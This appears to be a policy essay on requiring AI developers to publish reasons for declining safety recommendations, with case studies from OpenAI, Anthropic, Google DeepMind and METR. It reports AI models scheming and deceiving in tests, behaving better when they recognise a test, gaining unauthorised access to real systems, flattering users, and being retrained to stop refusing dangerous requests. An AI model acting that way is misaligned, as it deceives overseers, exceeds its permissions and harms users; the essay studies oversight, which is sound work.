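# Comply-or-explain disclosure for rejected safety recommendations at AI developers

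## Safety advice at AI developers and the rule under discussion

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, receive safety advice from their own staff, outside testers, auditors and expert panels. In most cases they may decline it without telling anyone. A comply-or-explain rule would require a developer either to follow a safety recommendation or to state publicly that it had declined it and why.

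Suppose that a developer is two weeks from releasing a model when its internal safety group finds from test results that skilled users can bypass the filters meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. The group recommends, in writing, a one-month delay while engineers strengthen the filters. The chief executive reads the recommendation, judges that the filters already reduce the risk enough, and releases the model on schedule. The company also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, which gives the test results and the company's reasons for thinking the model safe to release. Nobody outside the company learns that the safety group wanted another month. Nothing in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, would forbid any of these steps.

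The example contains both a finding and a recommendation, and the rule treats them differently. A finding is a reported fact about a risk, in this case that users can get round the filters. A safety recommendation is a specific, recorded proposal that the developer do, change, delay or refrain from something to reduce a risk, in this case the month's delay. An evaluator who reports only the weakness has not made a recommendation that management could decline. Anyone whose role includes making such proposals counts as an adviser, including the safety group. If the chief executive had granted one week instead of four, that would still be a declined recommendation, because the term covers partial refusals.

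### Two forms of comply or explain

Comply or explain is a rule that lets an organisation depart from a standard or recommendation if it publicly gives its reasons. The approach entered corporate governance with Britain's Cadbury Report of 1992. A code, rather than a binding law, sets out how boards should work, and each company listed on a stock exchange either follows a provision or publicly explains why it does not. Investors who find an explanation poor can sell their shares. The reasoning is that no single set of rules suits every company and that the people with money at stake are well placed to judge the exceptions. However, a company can meet the letter of the rule with stock text that gives no reason specific to the company or the decision.

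"Comply or explain" refers to two different arrangements. Under a company code, an organisation explains where it departs from public provisions written in advance for all companies of its kind. In the other arrangement, an organisation responds to a specific recommendation addressed to it, as an airline does when an accident investigator writes to it. The rule for AI developers is of the second kind, so the long experience with company codes only partly applies to it.

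One difference is that outsiders can see some departures from a corporate governance code for themselves. If a code calls for a separate chairman and chief executive and one person holds both posts, anyone can notice, whatever the company says. A recommendation to delay a model's release by a month is in a document that only the adviser and the managers have. A disclosure rule has to make the recommendation public before outsiders can judge the company's answer to it, and a company that wanted to evade the rule could claim that no recommendation existed. Readers can also compare many companies' reasons for departing from the same code provision, whereas advice about one model's filters may have no counterpart elsewhere.

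The larger difference is that an adviser at an AI developer has a working relationship with the company to protect, while the drafters of a code write for a whole market and have no such relationship with the company that departs from it. The adviser would know that a recommendation becomes public if the company refuses it, and might therefore word it more softly or more forcefully, or raise the matter only in conversation. Company codes offer no evidence about how advisers would respond, but they do offer evidence about whether managers give specific reasons when a rule requires them to explain, and whether readers use those explanations.

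AI developers have already made some promises like those companies make under corporate codes, but about their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but one condition is that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to discuss noteworthy departures from the safety practices it last described, and any public safety goals it missed. The company also promises to disclose each redaction in its published risk reports and to aim to justify it briefly. All of these promises concern departures from the company's own earlier statements, not from an adviser's recommendations.

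### Who advises and who decides

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found accountability provisions in all twelve. It counts any intention to set up internal or external oversight as accountability, and the provisions vary a good deal, as the three best-documented developers show.

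**OpenAI** separates advice from decision-making most clearly. Before the company releases a model covered by the framework, its Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, reviews a report on the model's capabilities. If the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, the group also assesses a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. The group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Management may therefore overrule the group, and it may also act without the group's advice, since OpenAI expressly denies the group the power to "filibuster". Management also appoints the group's chair and members,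 who serve one-year terms.

OpenAI's board of directors acts as the check on management. Its Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter in 2024, as the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured an undertaking that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Outsiders can hardly tell whether a decision complies with that undertaking unless somebody publishes the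 reasons for it.

OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its testing, its reasoning for a major deployment, and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", all subject to redaction. A recommendation against release would not clearly qualify, because a launch despite it shows that it was not decisive. Nothing else in the framework requires the company to tell outsiders that it rejected the group's advice. Employees, however, may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

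These arrangements may not last. The framework's second version dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the highest level of cyber capability for the first time. The status of the staff behind the advice is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

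**Anthropic** separates advisers from decision-makers less sharply. Every three to six months, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, and colleagues check it for gaps and weak methods. The draft and their feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They can overrule the staff who advised them, but Anthropic sets out no way to break a tie between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, which could be read as a veto, though Anthropic does not call it that.

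After the decision, the two must send it, with the report and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect directors to the board. Staff objections therefore reach people above management, though not the public. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models pose anyway. Outsiders get a redacted Risk Report with the company's reasons for proceeding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds some value in these reports because they let Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to go on.

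Anthropic's written policy also provides for public safety recommendations, the first half of a comply-or-explain rule. At least one external reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers models capable of automating AI research and its redactions prevent public readers from assessing the company's conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks for a public assessment that includes recommendations for reducing the risks further. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but that review may stay private. Anthropic would find it hard to suppress a public recommendation from a named outside adviser. But it does not commit to responding, so readers could see the advice and never learn whether Anthropic followed it.

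**Google DeepMind's** main review body, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases rather than only advising on them, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Staff also review a safety case, a detailed analysis meant to show that risks have been reduced to a manageable level, before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, extended that review to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. The company accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that such judgments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

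Google's advisory body is the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. It gives the board and management recommendations, which are not binding, on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. Google does not describe any power for management to override the Launch Review forum, and its account of the two bodies mentions no duty to disclose the Council's recommendations or forum members' reservations to outsiders. Google does publish its reasons for release, and it issued a report with Gemini 3 on why it considered the model safe to deploy. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current framework, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

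**Third-party evaluators** are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. They include METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and deception. Evaluators have no vote on a release, so management can disregard their recommendations. At OpenAI, their advice may not reach the chief executive in its original form, because outside expert opinions go to the Safety Advisory Group, which uses them as part of the evidence for its own recommendation. The public's access to the advice depends mostly on the evaluator's agreement with the developer. The agreement may include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove specified kinds of information from a report before publication. It may also provide for an embedded assessment, in which the evaluators have employee-like access to systems, staff and documents.

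**Internal audit** is common in listed companies and banks but still largely a proposal at AI developers. Internal auditors check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks on AI developers extend beyond narrow technical questions to governance or to compliance with safety frameworks. They suggest auditing release gates, escalation and override controls, among other things, so an auditor could in principle count how often management went against its advisers. Auditors do not decide on releases, and management could decline their recommendations unless the board stepped in. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI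 requires its signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and, according to Gomez and colleagues, to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but this duty does not extend to reporting outside the company.

### The rule in one clause

A plain version of the rule could read as follows:

> If a frontier developer decides not to follow some or all of a written safety recommendation from a designated adviser about the development or release of a model, it must publish a statement within 30 days of the decision. The statement must be signed by the developer's chief executive and set out what the adviser recommended, what the developer did instead, and its specific reasons.

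The clause covers only written recommendations from advisers whom the developer or a regulator has designated. The obvious candidate at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, and at Anthropic it might be the external reviewers. The chief executive signs the statement because that person has final authority at OpenAI and shares it at Anthropic. The statement must include the recommendation as well as the reply, because readers cannot understand the company's reasons without knowing what it rejected. The developer publishes the statement, redacting anything that would be dangerous to make public. The thirty-day deadline matches the one Anthropic already sets itself for publishing an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed.

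The clause gives the adviser no veto, so in the hypothetical case the chief executive could still release the model on schedule. But within a month, the company would have to publicly disclose that its safety group had asked for a delay and explain why the chief executive thought the filters were good enough without one.

### The argument for the rule

The case for such a clause rests on four premises.

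1. Developers decline safety recommendations, and people outside do not find out. The companies' own documents establish that this can happen. The premise is that it does happen, on matters of some weight.
2. Managers who must publish a refusal weigh the recommendation more carefully. This effect would come before any publication, at the moment when a chief executive considers what the signed statement would have to contain.
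3. Outsiders can judge the explanations. Regulators, investors, customers, journalists or rival experts must be able to tell a sound reason from a poor one, despite redactions and technical detail, and must have some means of acting on the difference.
4. Advisers stay candid. They go on putting unwelcome recommendations in writing, in terms as strong as before, although they know that a refusal will make their words public.

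The second and third premises describe separate ways the rule could produce a benefit, one through the manager's own caution and one through pressure from readers. The first depends on the second, because a chief executive has little to fear from an explanation that nobody can judge. All three of the other premises depend on the fourth, because they assume that advice is frank. If the fourth is false, the public could get a full account of how developers answered recommendations that their advisers had already weakened.

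## How AI developers have answered safety findings and warnings

The case for disclosure starts from the premise that developers reject important safety advice without outsiders finding out. Outsiders cannot count refusals that a company keeps private, but researchers can count how often companies respond publicly to safety findings that are already public, and they can examine the few cases in which a warning to a developer became public.

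### Public responses to outside findings

The broadest count of developers' responses is in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. They also set criteria in advance for significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

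That percentage depends on what counts as a response. The company had to take a specific step to reduce the risk, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and then document the step publicly and attribute it explicitly. A developer that fixed the problem within a week of reading a report but said nothing publicly would count as not having responded, as would one that announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. Even a company that published careful reasons for leaving its model alone would apparently fall among the 154, because explaining a decision does not reduce the risk. The missing responses do not show that companies did nothing, and the authors conclude only that public evidence is limited that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

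The study counts findings, many of which came with no recommendation to decline, so 86% is not a refusal rate either. Governments rarely forced companies to act. The study documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The study also leaves out most of the testing that companies cite when they release a model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal. The Belfer count also excludes advice from a developer's own safety staff, which management can most easily reject without outsiders knowing. Some developers rarely publish even the findings. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety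 test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine had one at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, but outsiders would not know what results an adviser had seen, let alone what the adviser proposed.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 "either internally or externally". Apollo had tested the snapshot, a version saved before training was complete, and found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when deception would help it reach a goal.

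Anthropic linked the behaviour to a fault in the snapshot, said it had since fixed the fault, and released a later version of the model. Apollo's tests used extreme scenarios, and Apollo thought many of the model's attempts at deception would have failed in practice.

Apollo objected to the snapshot, which Anthropic did not put on sale, though news coverage often presented this as a company releasing a model against an evaluator's advice. It was still unclear whether the problem was gone from the version that customers received. The system card gave Anthropic's own judgment on this, but no second recommendation from Apollo. A comply-or-explain rule would need to specify whether advice about one version of a model applies to the next, since a developer could otherwise retrain the model slightly and treat the recommendation as expired.

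### The testers who doubted a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. On 2 May, the company disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

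OpenAI had weighed testers' impressions against good results from automated evaluations and small trials in which users seemed to like the new version. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the new version and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat behavioural problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the measurements looked favourable.

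In this case, OpenAI launched a model despite the doubts of people whose job was to test it, and the public learned of those doubts only after the launch had gone wrong. If users had not complained, OpenAI would have had little reason to describe them. But a comply-or-explain rule might not have applied, because the testers reported unease about tone and style, and OpenAI's account does not describe any of them making a written recommendation to delay the launch.

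### OpenAI's well-being advisers and adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI appointed an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of outside specialists in subjects such as mental health and child development. OpenAI said at the time that it remained responsible for its own decisions. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, a feature later known as adult mode.

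The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had objected strongly to OpenAI's planned adult mode when they discussed it with the company that January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get round the age checks. OpenAI still planned to go ahead at that stage. It then postponed the feature, saying that other work had priority, and later in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

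It is hard to say whether OpenAI declined this advice. The company kept to the plan at first, which looks like a refusal, but the eventual outcome was close to what the advisers wanted. The council may have changed management's mind, or the commercial and technical difficulties alone may have led to that outcome. Outsiders know about the objections from press reports citing people familiar with the discussions, so they have neither the advisers' exact recommendation nor a reasoned answer from OpenAI. A deadline that ran from the company's decision would also have been hard to apply, because management may keep postponing a plan without ever making a final decision.

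### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has given Anthropic written recommendations and published them, so its reviews are a closer test of how a developer responds to formal advice. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed, and later said its follow-up questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

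The next reviews were more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and recommended investigating this further, along with misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

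In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed response options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but it agreed because of further evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

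Anthropic changed the reports in response to both reviews. METR then reviewed the changes and published a pair of reviews each time, with an appendix explaining how the two differed. A patient reader can work out some of Anthropic's changes from these documents, but the record comes from METR rather than the company. It is also much easier for a developer to rewrite an argument than to carry out the investigations a reviewer recommends.

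By October, the disagreement was about how much Anthropic's safety methods could show. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

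Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither. Its comments before publication led METR to clarify some wording and improve a point of method, but Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. The exchange dealt with the review's accuracy and did not commit Anthropic to changing its monitoring or tests.

METR's next piece of work drew a more substantial public answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access to the company, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models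 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report differed on how close AI had come to doubling the speed of the company's research. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), drawing on METR's findings, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The case shows that a published conclusion can be defensible and still hide how close the company thought the call was, although it did not involve declined advice.

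Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied within eight days that it broadly agreed with the conclusions, including METR's finding that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. White defended the redactions as commercially necessary and declined to give the committee the missing material, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. White did not address whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold. Byrne got a signed, specific answer, but he could ask only about matters METR had been free to mention in its published report.

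### Warnings that developers heeded

Developers also act on warnings, sometimes in ways that slow their own progress. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after a series of safety incidents in 2026.

In July, Anthropic reported that its own checks had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside company's test environment had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cites all of these incidents in describing the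 changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The company had already described both faults in earlier system cards, and the incidents then prompted further changes. This is equally consistent with advisers having asked for stronger measures earlier and been turned down, and with nobody having asked. Published findings cannot show which happened, because they leave out what people inside the company proposed in response.

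Outside scrutiny also helped uncover an incident before METR had recommended anything. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity, as it reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

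It is harder to establish how much the two companies slowed their training, and for how long. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers' claims about loss-of-control risk are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge a company's practices for themselves.

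### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The public learns that a developer overruled safety advice mainly when something goes wrong or someone leaks. OpenAI described its testers' doubts about GPT-4o because it had to explain a failed launch, and the press reported objections from the well-being council's confidential discussions.

Outsiders are more likely to learn of a refusal if it leads to visible harm, which distorts their picture in two ways. Suppose a developer declines 100 recommendations and five of those refusals lead to visible harm. Outsiders learn about all five, because journalists and regulators investigate, and about five of the other 95 through leaks. Half of the ten refusals they know about ended badly, so they may conclude that management is reckless, but only 5% of all the refusals ended badly. They also miss 90 refusals, so they underestimate how often the company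 overrules its advisers. Critics and defenders of the developers can therefore each find support in the known cases.

Companies' voluntary disclosures are also biased, because a developer with no good reply to a safety recommendation has less reason to publish it. Anthropic could publish Apollo's advice with little harm to itself because it could reply that it had fixed the fault and was releasing a different version. OpenAI's published list of recommendations it rejected for its gpt-oss models is therefore unusual. Contracts can also restrict what becomes public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause can let a developer withhold adverse findings, leaving only a statement that a review took place.

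Departing staff fill in some of the gaps, though usually in general terms. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety. This shows how one safety researcher saw the industry from within, but readers cannot tell from a general complaint which proposals management rejected or whether it had good reasons.

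Watchdog groups have more success challenging broken public promises, since they can compare a company's policy with its products. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project, which tracks such policies, questioned Google about an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 in February 2026. Google had promised new evaluations for any material increase in performance, and the update had more than doubled an earlier model's score on a test of abstract reasoning. A spokesperson first replied that the existing evaluations applied, then said when questioned further that Google had also run additional ones. The Midas Project could press for that answer because the promise and the score were both public. It would not have known to ask about a private recommendation.

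The evidence for the first premise is therefore uneven. It is well established that developers can decline advice without outsiders knowing, and when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it overrode its testers' doubts and disclosed this only afterward. No public evidence shows how often developers reject formal written recommendations or how serious the rejected ones are. Someone with access to internal records would have to count them. Anthropic has given a METR team employee-like access, and says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Evaluators with this access could ask how many recommendations management received and declined in a year, and publish both numbers without revealing what was recommended.

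## OpenAI's published list of rejected recommendations for gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it published a count of the safety recommendations it had received and declined, with some of its reasons. No rule required it to do so. METR, one of the outside reviewers, later published an account of how far OpenAI had followed its advice. The two accounts agree on most points, but not on a recommendation about how OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous.

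The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI cannot recall them or add safeguards to copies that people already have, so it wanted to know before release what a capable attacker could turn them into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tests. They wanted to see how close it could come to High capability under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On average, the retrained model performed worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that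 gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either.

### The terms of the review

Few organisations outside the largest developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat this kind of training. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to examine its methods and results instead, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It chose METR, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology.

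METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. In sample contract terms that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes an outside assessor's work and the terms of the contract itself. An adviser bound by those terms could not reveal a declined recommendation without the company's consent.

According to METR, OpenAI told reviewers that each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and propose either a better way to draw out the model's dangerous capabilities or an additional test. OpenAI also had to be able to carry out the recommendation within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited proposals for safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

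These limits had a practical justification, since a team close to a release can do little with advice that would take six months to follow. But they also determined in advance which recommendations OpenAI could publicly reject. A recommendation to delay the release by a month, like the safety group's in the hypothetical case, would have been out of scope, as would a proposal for a long laboratory study. OpenAI could therefore have fully answered every recommendation within scope without having to respond to an expert who thought the release was a mistake.

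The scope also left out some ways the model might become dangerous. OpenAI had specified the skills and resources of the attacker it was imitating and did not ask METR to consider anyone with more. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own purposes and then releases the new weights, which other people could develop further.

The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data, and test transcripts, then had an hour to question the paper's authors. The preliminary results came from o4-mini rather than gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments after receiving the reviewers' recommendations, so the advice came early enough to change the work. However, the reviewers had to write it before they could see how that model performed.

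### Two counts of the same advice

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Seven were about drawing out the model's capabilities, six were for additional tests, three were requests for information, and one was for a safeguard. The recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI later told METR which ones it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others.

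The public version appeared on the day of the release, in an appendix to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It combines all three reviewers' recommendations without identifying who made each one. METR reported the figure for its share of the adopted items and attributes that figure to OpenAI. METR also made its own count after reading the published paper.

| Recommendations | Adopted, by OpenAI's count | Implemented, by METR's count |
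|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 11 of 22 | not assessed |
| All reviewers, high-urgency | 9 of 12 | not assessed |
| METR | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| METR, high-urgency | not given separately | 5 of 6 |

A difference of one in 17 suggests that OpenAI's report of its own conduct was largely accurate. METR does not explain the difference, but it probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for a High rating, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR classes as only partially addressed.

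A developer must explain only the recommendations it declines, so once OpenAI listed this item as implemented, the item did not need a reason. The sample clause covers partial refusals and would have required OpenAI to explain what it had left undone. But if the developer alone decides what counts as implemented, it also decides when it must explain. Even a company acting in good faith may judge itself generously, because its staff know how much work they did and may give less weight to what is missing.

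An adviser is better placed than the developer to judge whether a change meets the request, but METR based its assessment on the published paper, so it could not confirm work that OpenAI had done only internally. It could also miss published evidence. METR had asked for graphs showing how biology and cybersecurity results changed when the model had more computing power or more attempts at each problem. It credited OpenAI with providing them for one evaluation, but Wallace and colleagues also include such graphs for cybersecurity. METR counted the item as implemented anyway, so its total was unaffected, but readers could find the discrepancy only because the paper was public. A rule could let the adviser record a verdict beside the developer's and require both to cite their evidence.

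By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's capabilities but only two of the six for additional tests. Each was supposed to be feasible within 14 business days, though perhaps not all of them together. Readers can therefore learn little about how receptive a developer is from an adoption rate of about half, unless they also know how much work each recommendation involved and how much it mattered.

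OpenAI's figures are inconsistent in two places. The company reports acting on 11 recommendations but lists ten. It also counts 12 high-urgency recommendations, but there can be at most 11, because METR gave that label to six and the other reviewers made only five recommendations of any kind. OpenAI may have merged some items or labelled one differently. Readers could have resolved the discrepancies quickly if OpenAI had numbered each recommendation and given its author, urgency and outcome.

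### The reasons OpenAI gave

By its own count, OpenAI declined 11 recommendations. It published reasons for three, which it describes as the high-urgency items it did not implement. None of the three appears among METR's six high-urgency items, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang. If so, OpenAI has published no reason for declining any of METR's recommendations. METR described only its high-urgency items in detail, so the public does not know what most of the declined recommendations proposed.

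In November 2025 OpenAI wrote of the review's recommendations that "we provided rationales for those we did not adopt". That matches METR's account of what the company told it privately, but the published list covers fewer than a third of the rejected recommendations. Limiting public explanations to urgent items is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but it means the urgency label determines which rejections get a public explanation. A rule with the same cut-off would therefore have to let the adviser assign that label.

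One of the three proposals concerned scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it use tools or work through a task. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in all its evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had partly run such experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from repeating everything. This reason would be vague on its own, but readers can compare it with the research paper, in which Wallace and colleagues report that none of the additional methods they tried in cybersecurity improved results by more than four percentage points. That finding gives the reason some support, although it does not settle what would have happened in biology.

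Another proposal, possibly from the same reviewer, was to stop using ProtocolQA when deciding whether a model had reached High capability. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the reviewer thought it covered the real risk imperfectly. OpenAI accepted that the test had limitations but argued that it provided a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. That answer addresses the specific proposal, but OpenAI also said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release, a reason a company could give for rejecting almost any recommendation.

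It is harder to say whether keeping the test was the cautious choice. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. If a model must beat the experts on every test to be rated High, then removing the one it fails makes a High rating, and the stricter safeguards that go with it, more likely. If OpenAI instead weighs the results together, an additional test could help it notice a danger. Readers would need to know OpenAI's criteria to tell which applies.

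The remaining proposal was to estimate how much an open model would add for someone already using closed models, which sometimes refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI answered that, in its past testing, closed models had not refused the harmless stand-in tasks that make up most of its evaluations, so the comparison would show little about truly malicious requests. This is a factual reason that an expert could dispute. But OpenAI mentioned one exception, a set of questions that closed models did refuse. The comparison might have been informative for that set, and OpenAI did not explain why it didn't run the comparison on those questions alone.

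Each of these explanations responds to the reviewer's actual proposal, so none is boilerplate. But each is only one to three sentences long, and OpenAI does not link them to the evidence they rely on. A specialist can partly judge them using the research paper, but a general reader probably cannot and would depend on specialists taking an interest. The case is mildly encouraging for the premise that outsiders can judge a developer's explanations.

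### The dispute over criteria for a High rating

METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High, a justification for them, and its reasons for including ProtocolQA. The criteria determine how to interpret all the other test results. For example, OpenAI reports two expert baselines for one multiple-choice biology test. Every model it tested beat 63%, the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the experts' consensus score. Whether the models performed above expert level therefore depends on which baseline is used.

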